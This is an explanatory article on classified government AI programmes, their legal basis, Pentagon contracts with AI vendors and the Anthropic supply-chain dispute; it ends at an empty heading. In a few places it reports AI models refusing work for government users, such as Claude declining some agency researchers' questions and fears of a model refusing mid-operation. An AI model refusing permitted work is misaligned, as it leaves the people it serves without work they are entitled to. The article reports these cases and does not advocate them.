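# Secret government AI programmes: classification, compartments and the limits on what researchers may say

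## What makes a government AI programme secret

A secret government AI programme is one in which a state develops, adapts or tests artificial intelligence and legally restricts who may know about some part of it. States usually do this through classification, in which an official formally marks information as needing protection and anyone who discloses it without permission risks a penalty. Most of the programmes that have come to light belong to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Much of their work runs on classified networks, which are government computer networks cut off from the public internet and approved for classified information. Secrecy seldom covers a whole programme, and several of the best-known ones started from a commercial product.

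One of these is Claude Gov, a set of models for agencies that work in classified environments. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, announced it in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* and said access was limited to people in those environments. A person familiar with the product told reporters that the models could run in top secret settings, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). Anthropic described the changes in general terms, saying that the adapted models refuse less often when given classified material and handle intelligence documents, certain languages and cybersecurity data better than the standard ones. It listed uses under broad headings such as strategic planning and threat assessment, and named no agency or operation.

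The public later learned about those uses mostly from journalists. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* mentions the Iran conflict and an operation against the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that US commanders used Anthropic's technology for "target identification" in Iran. Even the vendor may not know how its tools were used. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

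Claude is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Alignment is the question of whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers intend.

### Five things a government can hide

A government can hide a programme's existence, purpose, methods, data or results, and it can hide some of these while disclosing others. Hiding a programme's existence is the most complete form of secrecy. The US National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites, began work in 1961, but the government did not acknowledge it until 1992. Purpose means the tasks the system is used for. Methods include how engineers trained or adapted the model and which requests it will refuse. Data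 includes the material used for training and testing, and what users later type in. Results are the test scores, failures and consequences of use.

| Programme | Existence | Purpose | Methods | Data | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Public | Broad headings only | Outline only | Withheld | Withheld, apart from press reports |
| OpenAI models on Pentagon classified networks | Public | "All lawful purposes", with some stated limits | Partly public | Withheld | Withheld |
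| US government tests of AI cyber capability | Public | Public | Classified | Presumably classified | Shared with developers "as appropriate" |

OpenAI published part of its contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The published part shows that the models run only in the cloud, that OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and that company engineers with security clearances assist the users. In a version of the contract that the government released to The Intercept, every word under the heading "System Oversight" is blacked out. The text on testing and refining special "OpenAI Mission Models" is also blacked out, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). Outsiders therefore know that oversight terms exist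 but cannot judge whether they are any good.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross the threshold to count as a "covered frontier model". The test is secret, even though the models belong to private companies and many will be sold to the public. Hiding test questions also has an ordinary technical purpose, because developers can train a model on questions they have seen.

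Officials sometimes keep quiet about results even when no law requires them to. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that he used to discuss testing with reporters, but made clear that he would not discuss anything sensitive. "I owe it to people to talk about this," he said.

### The US classification order

The rules for most classified information in the United States come from an executive order, number 13526, issued by President Obama (2009), in *Classified National Security Information*. A legal guide for journalists, Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, lists it as the current governing order. It has three levels, and each depends on the harm that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorised disclosure:

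- Confidential: damage to national security
- Secret: serious damage
- Top Secret: exceptionally grave damage

At every classification level, the official classifying the information must be able to identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. Agencies can restrict access further through compartments and special access programmes, which admit only people approved for them by name.

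An official may classify information only if four conditions are met. The official must have the authority to classify. The US government must own or control the information, or have produced it or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight listed categories, and its disclosure must threaten damage of the kind just described. Several of the categories could cover AI work, including military operations, intelligence methods, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. Another is "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", which could include a report that a model on a military network is easy to trick. Officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if the combination reveals something the separate facts do not, and this could apply to a dataset assembled from open sources.

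Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials authorised by designation or written delegation may classify information for the first time. There are hundreds of such officials, according to an Air Force notice described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Everyone else classifies "derivatively", by copying the markings from a secret document onto a summary of it, or by following a written guide that lists what is secret in a given programme. An engineer who writes up a test of a model on a classified network does the same, applying a decision that may have been made years earlier by someone who had never heard of the test.

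The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. If they have significant doubt about the need to classify information, they must leave it unclassified. They also may not classify basic scientific research "not clearly related to the national security".

These limits are weaker in practice than they look. The ban on hiding error depends on the official's motive. A record of a failed AI system can both embarrass an agency and help an enemy, and an official who classifies it because it could help an enemy has followed the rule. The order encourages cleared people who hold the information to challenge its classification, but outsiders cannot use that procedure because they do not know what there is to challenge. The rule about doubtful cases gives nobody a right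 to go to court. The research exemption probably covers a paper on a general training method but probably not one that applies the method to choosing targets, and the government makes the first judgement about which papers are exempt. Information also stays classified after a leak, so a cleared researcher may be unable to confirm what newspapers have already reported.

### Why a company's model is not classified by default

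If a company trains a frontier model with its own money, staff and data, the model does not meet the second of the four tests, however dangerous it may be, because the government did not produce it and does not own or control it. The company may therefore publish the weights or describe the training method without breaking the classification order. But secret government documents used to adapt the model remain secret. The answers the model gives from those documents are generally secret too, as are the reports a contractor writes for an agency about the model's performance, even if a version of the model is public.

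The June 2026 order on AI does not change this boundary. Companies may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms that include confidentiality. The order also specifies that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or clearance before publication.

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear materials used in them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has removed the data from the category. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because no official has to mark it before it is restricted. The government reads the law as applying equally to a federal physicist and a student working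 from library books.

Courts have not settled how far the born-secret doctrine applies to private citizens. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had worked from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no appeals court ruled on the question. A born-secret rule for AI would go much further than classifying more government projects, because it would apply to private laboratories and universities that have no government contract.

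### Company confidentiality and export control

Most of what the public does not know about frontier models is secret for commercial reasons. Companies keep model weights and training methods as trade secrets, and their employees sign confidentiality agreements. An employee who discloses this information is usually fired or sued, although stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. A company can lift its own secrecy whenever it likes, but it has no power to lift secrecy imposed by the government, even for facts about its own product.

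Military secrecy and corporate confidentiality often cover the same page. The Intercept found that when the Pentagon added new items to its AI contracts, it blacked out the descriptions on both grounds. A government may also want to protect a company's secrets without classifying them. A presidential memo of June 2026 directed agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

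Export control, a third restriction, depends on who receives a technology. US rules can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or shows it to a foreign national in the US, regardless of who owns the technology. Two American colleagues may discuss the same material freely, and the rules generally don't cover published information. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

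### Britain and China

Britain also has three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, but these are administrative policy, and separate statutes set the criminal offences. Under the Official Secrets Act 1989, a member of the security and intelligence services commits an offence by disclosing any information about that work without authority, even if the disclosure does no harm. For other officials and government contractors, prosecutors must generally show that the disclosure caused damage or was likely to. The National Security Act 2023 added an offence of obtaining or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign power, which gives private AI laboratories some protection without making their work a state secret. China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, also has three levels, at which information normally stays classified for up to 30, 20 and 10 years. It defines state secrets as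 matters that bear on state security and national interests, and lists science and technology among the fields covered. The definition does not require government ownership, so a Chinese company's research could fall under this law more easily than an American company's could fall under the US order.

### How outsiders learn anything

Contracts are the most detailed source on current programmes. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records, and obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Only one of the contracts it had received by September 2026 dealt with deployment on classified networks. Contracts record what a department buys, so they don't cover work that government staff do themselves. It can also be hard to tell what the parties promised. One released document called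 for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, and both OpenAI and the Pentagon now describe it as a draft. The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft.

Official announcements and budgets disclose few details. In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* named eight companies and described the permitted use as "lawful operational use". Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defence secretary that neither Congress nor the public had received meaningful details of the contracts' safeguards or of how the military used the tools. The US government publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending but keeps nearly all the detail classified.

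Disputes between vendors and the government are more informative. Anthropic wanted contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon refused, and the dispute went to court. As a result, a senior official answered reporters' questions about classified systems in September 2026. He said that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A vendor on good terms with its customer generates no such record, so the public picture of classified AI overrepresents Anthropic. Leaks overrepresent dramatic uses, such as air campaigns, and leave out mundane ones, such as logistics tools. Nearly all of this evidence is American, partly because the United States does so much and partly because of its disclosure law and its press, so a thin public record on China is poor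 evidence that China is doing little.

Declassified histories are the fullest source, but they arrive last. Officials choose much of what comes out early, and that choice can rest with very few people. In July 2026 Trump said that one man, Pulte, could declassify "whatever" he wanted (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*). Routine declassification is slow. The Air Force notice described frequent over-classification and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. Under the 2009 order, if the official cannot set an earlier date, information normally stays secret for 10 years, or for up to 25 if it is more sensitive. On that schedule, the records of the 2026 deployments would begin to open in 2036, and some would stay closed until 2051.

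## How classified AI programmes are organised

A state can get AI for secret work in four main ways. An agency can build its own system, run a company's model on a classified network, have a company train a copy of its model on secret data, or work through a national laboratory. The choice largely determines who can alter the model and who can withdraw it.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who owns | Who staffs | Where the model runs |
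|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house system | The agency, often with contractors | The state | Officials, soldiers and cleared contractors | The agency's own systems |
| Commercial model on a classified network | A company | The company owns the model, the state its data | Government users, with help from company engineers | Usually a commercial provider's secure cloud |
| Training on classified data (planned in the US) | A company supplies the model, which then learns from government data | The state owns the data; ownership of the new weights is unclear | Government staff and a few cleared company employees | Accredited data centres |
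| National laboratory programme | Laboratory scientists and company partners | Mixed | Mostly employees of the contractors that run the laboratories | Laboratory supercomputers and partners' clouds |

The categories overlap in practice. A national laboratory can run a commercial model, and an in-house system can contain a lot of contractors' software.

### Systems built inside an agency

The National Reconnaissance Office, the US spy-satellite agency, has a system called Sentient. The Verge described it in 2019 using released documents and an agency statement, and traced the research back to at least 2010. Sentient takes in large amounts of intelligence data, learns what normal activity looks like, flags deviations and helps decide where to point satellites next. The office confirms that the programme exists but keeps its data sources and performance secret. Sentient is older than today's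 language models and has a much narrower purpose. Nothing public shows whether the office has since added a frontier model to it.

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, had trained a language model on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a chatbot-like tool that analysts could question about people under surveillance. It needed a model that understood everyday spoken Arabic, and the models then available handled the formal written language better. The reporters relied on former officials and a public talk by a former military technologist, so the evidence that the project existed is fairly good. There is much less evidence about how well the model worked. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had deployed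 it.

An agency that trains and hosts its own model is not bound by a vendor's usage policy, and no vendor can cut off its access. In September 2025, for example, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. But few agencies employ people who can train a large model, and the Israeli project reportedly drew on reservists with experience at big technology companies.

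### Commercial models on classified networks

Much more is known about the second arrangement, in which several organisations handle the same model. A developer trains it, and a cloud company hosts it in data centres approved for secret work. A software contractor may then build it into a tool for officials. TechSpot reported that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing for the Pentagon's deployments, which saves the department from building new infrastructure.

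US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a company that makes data-analysis software. The Pentagon had Claude Gov from March 2025. Many military users used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system, which analysts use to combine intelligence and identify targets, so they were as much Palantir's customers as Anthropic's.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for prototypes of military AI tools. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) described the purpose as developing AI workflows for key national security missions. The contract papers that The Intercept obtained in 2026 show a closer relationship than an ordinary software sale. The intended uses ranged from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting".

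All four companies agreed to a clause on sharing information. The Pentagon could give them test datasets based on military tasks, briefings on operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and how the technology was likely to develop, comment on its AI strategy, and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. Google also agreed to run seminars on responsible AI and to brief officials on how US adversaries use the technology. Some of these briefings would take place in classified settings.

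The Pentagon hoped that this exchange would lead to "iterative refinement" of frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Military needs could therefore influence a company's models even if no secret document entered the training data. For instance, a developer that receives a military benchmark learns which tasks the military cares about and can work on them.

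The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. She said the forecasts companies have published so far offer little evidence and favour risks that suit them, and she would rather the public relied on independent assessments. The Pentagon still has a reason to ask the companies, because they see their unreleased models before anyone else does. Khlaaf's objection is strongest if officials have no other forecasts to compare with the companies'.

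A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract allows the company's engineers who assist military users to work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that such close integration cast doubt on the limits the companies claim to have placed on military use. Working there may also give OpenAI a better chance of noticing misuse, but secrecy rules would restrict what an engineer could tell colleagues back at the company.

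### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train commercial models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon. A military user may have a legitimate reason to make the same request, so some adjustment is normal when a model moves to a classified network. The document calling for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" went further than that.

It is disputed whether that document was a draft, but The Intercept quoted an OpenAI spokesman as saying that the Pentagon had proposed the language and removed it when OpenAI objected. It is less clear what OpenAI accepted. The clause appears in a contract version numbered P00003, and in a separate paper that both sides signed on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same number. The two sides may have used one number for successive drafts, which would fit OpenAI's account. Outsiders cannot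 check this without an unredacted copy of the final text.

The Intercept also found no section on system oversight in the papers it received on Google and xAI, although OpenAI's amendment has one. This is only weak evidence that Google and xAI accepted less oversight, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

In May 2026 the Pentagon named eight suppliers: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. A Pentagon official said some had active contracts while others had only agreed to sign one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model. OpenAI said its listing referred to the deal it had made in February.

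According to a source who spoke to the newspaper, Nvidia's agreement covers its Nemotron models but not its chips. Nemotron's weights are open, so the Pentagon can inspect the models, modify them and run them without Nvidia's help. The arrangement is close to in-house development, because a company that has handed over the weights can no longer filter requests or withdraw the model. OpenAI keeps more control because its deal is cloud-only.

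Most military staff use AI on a separate unclassified platform, GenAI.mil. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* reports that it has 1.7 million active users, out of about 3 million staff. They use its versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for jobs such as document work and market research. One official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents. The classified deployments may work better or worse, and GenAI.mil's large user numbers are not evidence of how well they work.

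### The Anthropic dispute

The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's original agreement did not let the government use Claude for every lawful purpose, and that such a clause is unusual in defence contracts. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts. Anthropic was then negotiating a follow-up deal for classified networks. It wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

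Amodei argued that current models were too unreliable to control such weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, which can assemble scattered, legally obtained data into a detailed picture of a person's life. The Pentagon replied that defence software had to be available for "all lawful purposes" and accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, the Los Angeles Times reported.

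The disagreement was about whether existing law was a sufficient limit. Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the Pentagon little further if the law already forbade both uses, but otherwise "all lawful purposes" could include them. The Pentagon also worried that a model might refuse an order, or its maker dispute one, in the middle of an operation. Contractual exceptions make that more likely, because somebody has to decide whether a given mission falls under them.

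OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the agreement reflected company principles against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. The published wording is weaker than the similar-sounding terms the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. It bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The government can change its own policy, so this protects less than a flat ban would.

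On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a company's products out of its contracts, including subcontractors' work. Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while the case continued (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed the limited financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

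On 27 August, a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public statements and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The court noted that immediately after the designation, the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic and told the company that the two sides were "very close". The government would probably not have done this if it truly feared sabotage.

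The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one, under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law at issue in California concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Act covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. The dissenting judge read a requirement of malicious intent into the Act as well, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

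Two pieces of evidence mattered particularly to the majority. Researchers at one agency had found Claude unwilling to answer some of their questions, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. The government had dropped its claim that the company could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It adds that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals. The two courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge thought it was retaliating against Anthropic for speech, while the Washington majority thought it was responding to the company's refusal of a contract term.

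This reasoning could apply to other suppliers. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and suppliers of closed models normally provide the updates. The Pentagon would still have to show that each exclusion was reasonable and that no milder measure would be enough, but it would not have to prove bad faith.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the September ruling stands and the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under the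 second law. The California injunction still blocks the other designation. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing.

Meanwhile the Pentagon had been replacing Claude. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, estimated in September that about 90% of the work had moved, and told Vincent that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September. Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. He said that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. No independent test supports that comparison, and Michael was defending his own department's decision. If his 90% figure is about right, the Pentagon moved most of its work off a deeply embedded model in a little over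 six months.

### Training on classified data

On most classified networks, a language model receives a user's question and the relevant secret documents as input, but its weights do not change, so it does not learn from them. When Microsoft put GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies in 2024, it kept the model static to prevent such learning.

When a developer trains a model on classified documents, it adjusts the model's numerical weights so that the model predicts the documents better. The model learns vocabulary, patterns and facts, and may later reproduce some of them for a user who never saw the documents. An agency can delete a document from a database, but it has no simple way to remove what a model has learned from it. The trained model would therefore need its own protection, and it might carry information from one compartment to another.

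The Pentagon has discussed letting companies such as OpenAI and xAI train military versions of their models on classified data. MIT Technology Review first reported the discussions in March 2026, citing a US defence official. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would go into a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Officials wanted to first measure how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

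Nobody has publicly confirmed that the classified training has begun. The account comes from one official, and the secrecy of the data centres would make an unannounced start hard to detect. Earlier contracts covered training computer-vision models, which interpret images. The new plan would train general language models on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. If the reports on Unit 8200 are right, Israel had already trained a language model on secret intercepts.

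Owning the data does not determine who owns the trained weights, since those would combine the company's model with the government's secrets. The company could hardly take its copy back to an ordinary office, and the government might not be free to give the weights to a rival company for further work. An agency changing suppliers might then have to repeat the training with a different model, making a move like the one away from Claude slower and more expensive.

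### National laboratories and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors, often universities or companies, run all but one. Three of the laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons. They have large supercomputers and many staff with security clearances, so they can do secret AI work that an ordinary agency could not.

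Classified programmes also use commercial models. OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a government supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network later that year.

The Genesis Mission is much broader. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to connect the laboratories' computers, scientific data and AI models in one platform. The order calls for foundation models (general models that researchers can adapt to many tasks) for particular sciences, and for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of research. The department said in December 2025 that it had agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI.

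The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. But the government has published the order, its deadlines and the names of the partners, and much of the work concerns energy, materials and basic science. Access to the platform is restricted, and the order requires the platform to follow classification and security rules. Work that uses nuclear weapons data remains secret. Other material, such as companies' proprietary data and export-controlled information, is not secret but is not freely available either.

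Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026 to coordinate federal AI policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The force has 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI, according to MeriTalk, and its published tasks do not include developing models.

### China and Britain

Evidence on China comes mainly from research papers and procurement notices. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers, some of them from an institute under the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work and called the result ChatBIT. They described building the model in a paper, which contains little evidence that soldiers used it. Reuters later found army tenders that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In 2025, researchers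 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied thousands of AI-related military contract notices and found many civilian companies and universities among the winners.

Together, these sources suggest that China's military adapts models first made for civilian use, much as the US military does. They provide less evidence about ownership, staffing or where the models run. A tender records what a unit wanted, but the unit may never have received it. The army also has reason to keep its most sensitive purchases off public websites, so published tenders probably overrepresent routine work.

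The evidence on Britain is better sourced but includes little about how officials actually use AI. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that the intelligence agencies had hired Amazon Web Services to host secret material. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Google a £400 million contract to supply a cloud isolated from the internet. These deals fit the commercial arrangement, but hosting contracts do not show which models officials run or what they use them for. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, does extensive work on frontier models, but companies build the models it tests.

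### No evidence of a secret government frontier model

No public evidence shows that any government has secretly trained its own frontier model from scratch. Sentient analyses intelligence and directs satellites. Unit 8200's project comes closest, but reports describe a specialised model for Arabic and do not suggest it is near the frontier. The American deployments and ChatBIT all began with models that companies had trained.

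Some public institutions have openly trained language models from scratch. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025, including its weights and details of its training data. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models of its time, but it shows that a state can organise this kind of training. Reaching the frontier would take far more computing power. Some people have proposed government projects to build AGI, an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks, but these proposals are not evidence that such a project exists.

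The lack of evidence for a secret government frontier model is a stronger reason to doubt that one exists in the United States than in China, because American contracts, lawsuits and journalists have exposed a good deal of other classified AI work. Even in the United States, it does not rule out smaller models trained from scratch on secret data, which would need far less equipment and fewer people than a frontier model.

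## Dividing knowledge into compartments

A security clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with information up to a certain level, such as Top Secret. To see a particular document at that level, the person must also have a task that requires it, and whoever holds the document must agree that the task does. This rule, called need to know, covers all classified information.

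A compartment is a set of classified information open only to people whom an official has approved by name, whatever their clearance. A junior analyst may have access when a general with a higher clearance does not. An engineer who tests a language model for one military programme may have no way of learning that another programme down the corridor uses the same model and has found a fault in it.

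### How a compartment works

The United States has two main systems of compartments. Intelligence agencies use sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, for material that could reveal their sources and methods. An SCI document has an ordinary classification level plus the name of its compartment, though people often describe SCI as a level above Top Secret. Staff handle SCI in specially built facilities. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) describes thick concrete walls, armed guards, computers with no outside connection, and zones where nobody may carry a phone or fitness tracker.

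The other system is the special access programme, which has stricter rules than its classification level would normally require. According to the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the department uses one when the threat to particular information is exceptional and ordinary protection would not be enough, or when a statute demands it. The two systems overlap: AcqNotes' *Special Access Program* describes the SCI control systems as perhaps the best-known special access programmes in intelligence. There are three kinds:

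- Acknowledged: the government admits that the programme exists but keeps its details secret.
- Unacknowledged: the programme's existence is itself a secret. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Timber Wind, a project to develop a nuclear-powered rocket, which was once in this category.
- Waived: an unacknowledged programme with still tighter access, which the defence secretary has exempted from normal reporting to Congress, so that only eight senior members may hear of it.

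An unacknowledged AI programme would leave no official trace, so outsiders cannot use the Pentagon's announced deployments to estimate how many such programmes exist.

The Department of Defense arranges its special access programmes as a tree. Its *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024) puts broad "umbrellas" at the top, compartments below them and sub-compartments below those. A person with access to one part of the tree normally has access to everything beneath it, but not to the neighbouring branches.

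Officials call admission to a compartment "reading in". Someone who already has access nominates a candidate and explains what the candidate needs to know and could contribute. The candidate must have a Secret or Top Secret clearance and an acceptable background investigation or continuous vetting, agree to a possible random polygraph test, and sign a non-disclosure agreement. An official with authority over that compartment then approves or refuses the request. Contractors get access only to the information their contract covers. The department keeps a central record of who has access to what. When a person no longer needs access, a security officer "reads out" that person by removing their name from the list and reminding them that their duty of secrecy continues.

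A specialist cannot apply to join an unacknowledged programme, because the nomination has to come from inside. If the programme has a fault that only this specialist would recognise, someone inside must first realise that they need outside help.

The 2024 rules address this problem in only some programmes. The Department of Defense intends its Joint Force Integration programmes to be shared more widely among military commands. When officials decide who may join one, they must consider whether the candidate could help separate but related programmes collaborate. For Strategic Enabler programmes, which are shared more narrowly, they may not consider this. The most closely held work is therefore the hardest to join for someone whose main value is in making connections. Some people have access to every programme because of their position, and designated officials must make sure that programmes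 do not duplicate one another. But these officials oversee many programmes and are unlikely to go through the test results of each.

Compartments can also remain in place after a programme closes. The department may archive the information under the old restrictions and allow access only to a few special-access offices and anyone they later approve. A new team could then repeat a failed experiment without learning that somebody had already tried it.

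### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the US Army, held that each person should know everything needed for their job and nothing else. Bill Wilcox, a chemist, started work at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1943 and handled uranium there. Staff faced imprisonment if they called it anything but its codename, "Tuballoy", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview (2006)*.

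Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, was a partial exception. Its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, held colloquia at which scientists from different groups discussed the laboratory's problems. Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, a talk he gave some thirty years later, recalled meetings "of everybody together". He had already seen the value of moving between groups when his team leader at Princeton sent him to Chicago to learn about each group's problem in turn. There Feynman suggested a method that solved in half an hour a problem one group had worked on for three months. Openness was also a security risk, since Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who lived in Feynman's dormitory, was passing secrets to the Soviet Union.

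The exception did not cover everyone at Los Alamos. The Army had recruited young men with engineering ability to run the laboratory's IBM calculating machines, which worked out how much energy a bomb would release. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant. When Feynman took over the group, Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for him to explain the work to the men. Feynman said the group had finished three problems in the nine months before and nine in the three months after, a ninefold increase in speed. He credited the explanation, after which the men worked nights without supervision and invented better methods.

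The explanation probably helped, but other things also changed. The group's previous head had become so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he stopped supervising it. The group also began running two or three problems through the machines at once. Nobody can now separate these effects, and the numbers come only from Feynman.

### Unsafe uranium at Oak Ridge

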